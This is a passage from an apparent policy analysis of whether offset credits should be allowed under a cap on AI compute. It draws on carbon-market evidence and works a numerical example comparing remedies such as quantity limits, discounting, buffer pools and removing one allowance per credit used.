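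Romm and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and report that the most widely used programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. They think a few kinds of project can work, including landfill gas capture and certain cookstoves. According to Probst and colleagues, the most reliable rules for cookstoves measure fuel or stove use directly, while others rely on surveys. That is encouraging for compute, because data centres already meter it, but a meter can't show what a company would have done without the credit.

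### The cheapest credits to offer

Companies know more than the regulator about what they would have done anyway. A company that was going to cut its emissions regardless will sell credits at almost any price, while one that needs the money to make the cut will sell only if the price covers its cost. Credits that represent no extra reduction therefore enter the market first. *The Economics of Carbon Offsets* (Bushnell, 2010) identifies this problem, called adverse selection, as one of the incentive problems that arise when sellers know more than regulators.

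Even if baselines are right on average, a project whose emissions would have been below its baseline anyway can claim the difference without reducing anything, as Bento, Kanbur and Leard (2012) explain in *Super-Additionality*. In California's forest programme, the baseline was often the average amount of carbon stored in similar forests nearby. A study of 90 projects, one of those that Probst and colleagues use, found that owners mostly enrolled land that had been logged less than average for decades before the projects began.

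In the running example, three developers share 15 allowances and want 24 − 3p units of compute at price p. Suppose they can also buy credits from outside companies. One of these has a baseline of 10 units but had already planned to use 8, so it can sell 2 credits for doing nothing. The others have accurate baselines, and together they cut p/2 units when a credit sells for p. The market clears when

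24 − 3p = 15 + 2 + p/2,

which gives a price of 2 instead of 3. The developers use 18 units, covered by 15 allowances and 3 credits, but outside companies have really cut only 1 unit.

In general, if developers use G credits and a share s of them is real, the developers' compute is Q + G and outside compute falls by sG. Net use is therefore

Q + (1 − s)G.

Here G is 3 and s is one third, so net use is 17. If only one credit in six were real, as in the carbon studies, net use with 3 credits would be 17.5.

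The equilibrium still exists, because the supply of credits grows smoothly as the price rises. But a cap of 15 now allows 17. The regulator couldn't detect this from the market price, which would also be 2 if all three credits were real.

### The case for allowing credits

If every baseline in the example were accurate, the price would be about 2.57 and the developers would buy about 1.29 credits. Net use would be exactly 15. Some compute would move from outside companies that have little use for it to developers that value it more, and together they would gain about 1.9, almost half of what the three developers gain by trading with each other.

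Credits can also reach companies the regulator cannot cap, such as those abroad. Calel and colleagues note that the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, the largest offset programme, supported more than $90 billion of renewable energy investment in developing countries, though their results suggest that much of it would have happened anyway. Malte Toetzke, one of the researchers behind the 2024 assessment, says in a statement from TUM (2024) that credits can be an important investment in projects that are hard to finance otherwise. Safety research outside the big companies might be one such project. The AI Futures Project would let developers meet part of their safety requirement by donating compute to non-profits.

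These benefits have to be weighed against the damage from bad credits. For the Chinese manufacturers, VoxDev puts the gains from trade at $7 a ton for sellers and $14 for European buyers, compared with $89 in climate damage.

### Which remedies would work for compute?

Carbon regulators have tried several ways to limit the damage. Applied to the running example, they give these results:

| Rule | Allowance price | Credits used | Real cuts | Net use |
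|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Unlimited credits | 2 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| At most 2 credits | 2.33 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| At most 1 credit | 2.67 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Two credits needed per unit of compute | 2.56 | 2.64 | 0.64 | 15.68 |
| One allowance removed per credit used | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

Limiting the quantity of offset credits limits the damage from bad ones, even if the regulator can't judge any project. Québec has let companies cover up to 8% of their emissions with credits and will lower this limit to 6% starting in 2027, according to ICAP's *Québec tightens updates its cap-and-trade regulation* (2026). If every credit were worthless, an 8% limit would let emissions exceed the cap by at most 8.7%, and a 6% limit by 6.4%.

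But a limit also makes the remaining credits worse. When the developers in the example can use only 2 credits, the price of a credit falls to zero and only the company that did nothing still sells. Net use stays at 17. *Bigger is Better*, a working paper by the economists Arthur van Benthem and Suzi Kerr, also concludes that limits lower the price and quality of offsets. Québec's limit didn't make companies choose good credits either. Up to 2023, 96% of the credits they used came from California, where most credits are for the forest management projects that show little benefit.

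Discounting requires more than one credit for each unit. In the example, a two-for-one rule reduces net use to 15.68, but the real share falls from a third to about a quarter because the lower price drives out companies that would have made real cuts. No exchange rate brings net use down to 15 in the example. Van Benthem and Kerr also find that discounting can't reduce the share of worthless credits, whereas strict baselines generally can. If the regulator lowered every baseline in the example by 2 units, the free credits would disappear, but the other companies would have to cut 2 units before they earned any credits, so they might leave too.

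A buffer pool holds back some credits from every project to cover reductions that don't last. If a forest burns, the regulator cancels credits from the pool. Even for forests, these pools have been too small. Probst and colleagues cite a study of 57 projects that received on average 26.5% more credits than a proper allowance for risk would have justified. For compute, the bigger problem is that many reductions could fail at once. Fires rarely destroy every forest in the same year, but if the price of compute jumped, many companies might switch their idle chips back on at the same time, which would exhaust the pool.

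California's rule that buyers must replace invalid credits would protect a compute cap less well than it protects an emissions cap. A tonne saved later makes up fairly well for a tonne emitted now, but giving up compute next year doesn't undo a model trained this year. The rule would still give developers a reason to check what they buy, which buyers of voluntary carbon credits have mostly lacked. Romm and colleagues report that 87% of the credits used by the 20 largest corporate users from 2020 to 2023 came from project types with a high risk of exaggerating their emissions cuts.

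Auditors need better incentives as well. In one United Nations programme, host countries chose and paid the firms that audited them. Claims of additionality were implausible in 77% of sampled projects approved by the largest auditor, compared with 12% for the other auditors. A compute regulator could avoid this by appointing and paying the auditors itself. It could also run the only registry, since carbon projects that one registry rejects can often apply to another.

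Of the remedies, California's new rule protects the cap best. It removes one allowance for every credit used, which LAO describes as placing offsets "under the cap". Once the example reaches a steady state, the developers have 11.5 allowances and 3.5 credits each year, so they use 15 units, and real cuts outside the capped group reduce net use to 13.5. Even if every credit represented no real cut, net use would be no higher than 15.

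The price then stays at 3, so the developers lose the savings that were the main argument for credits. Whoever would have received the missing allowances also bears a cost. Because California removes the allowances a year late, the developers could use 18 units in the first year, which matters if the cap is meant to slow AI down. A compute regulator could prevent this by holding back enough allowances in advance.

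VoxDev recommends replacing offsets with a large system that covers all sources of emissions. In the example, the outside company that planned to use 8 units would then need 8 allowances, and nobody would have to guess what it might otherwise have done.
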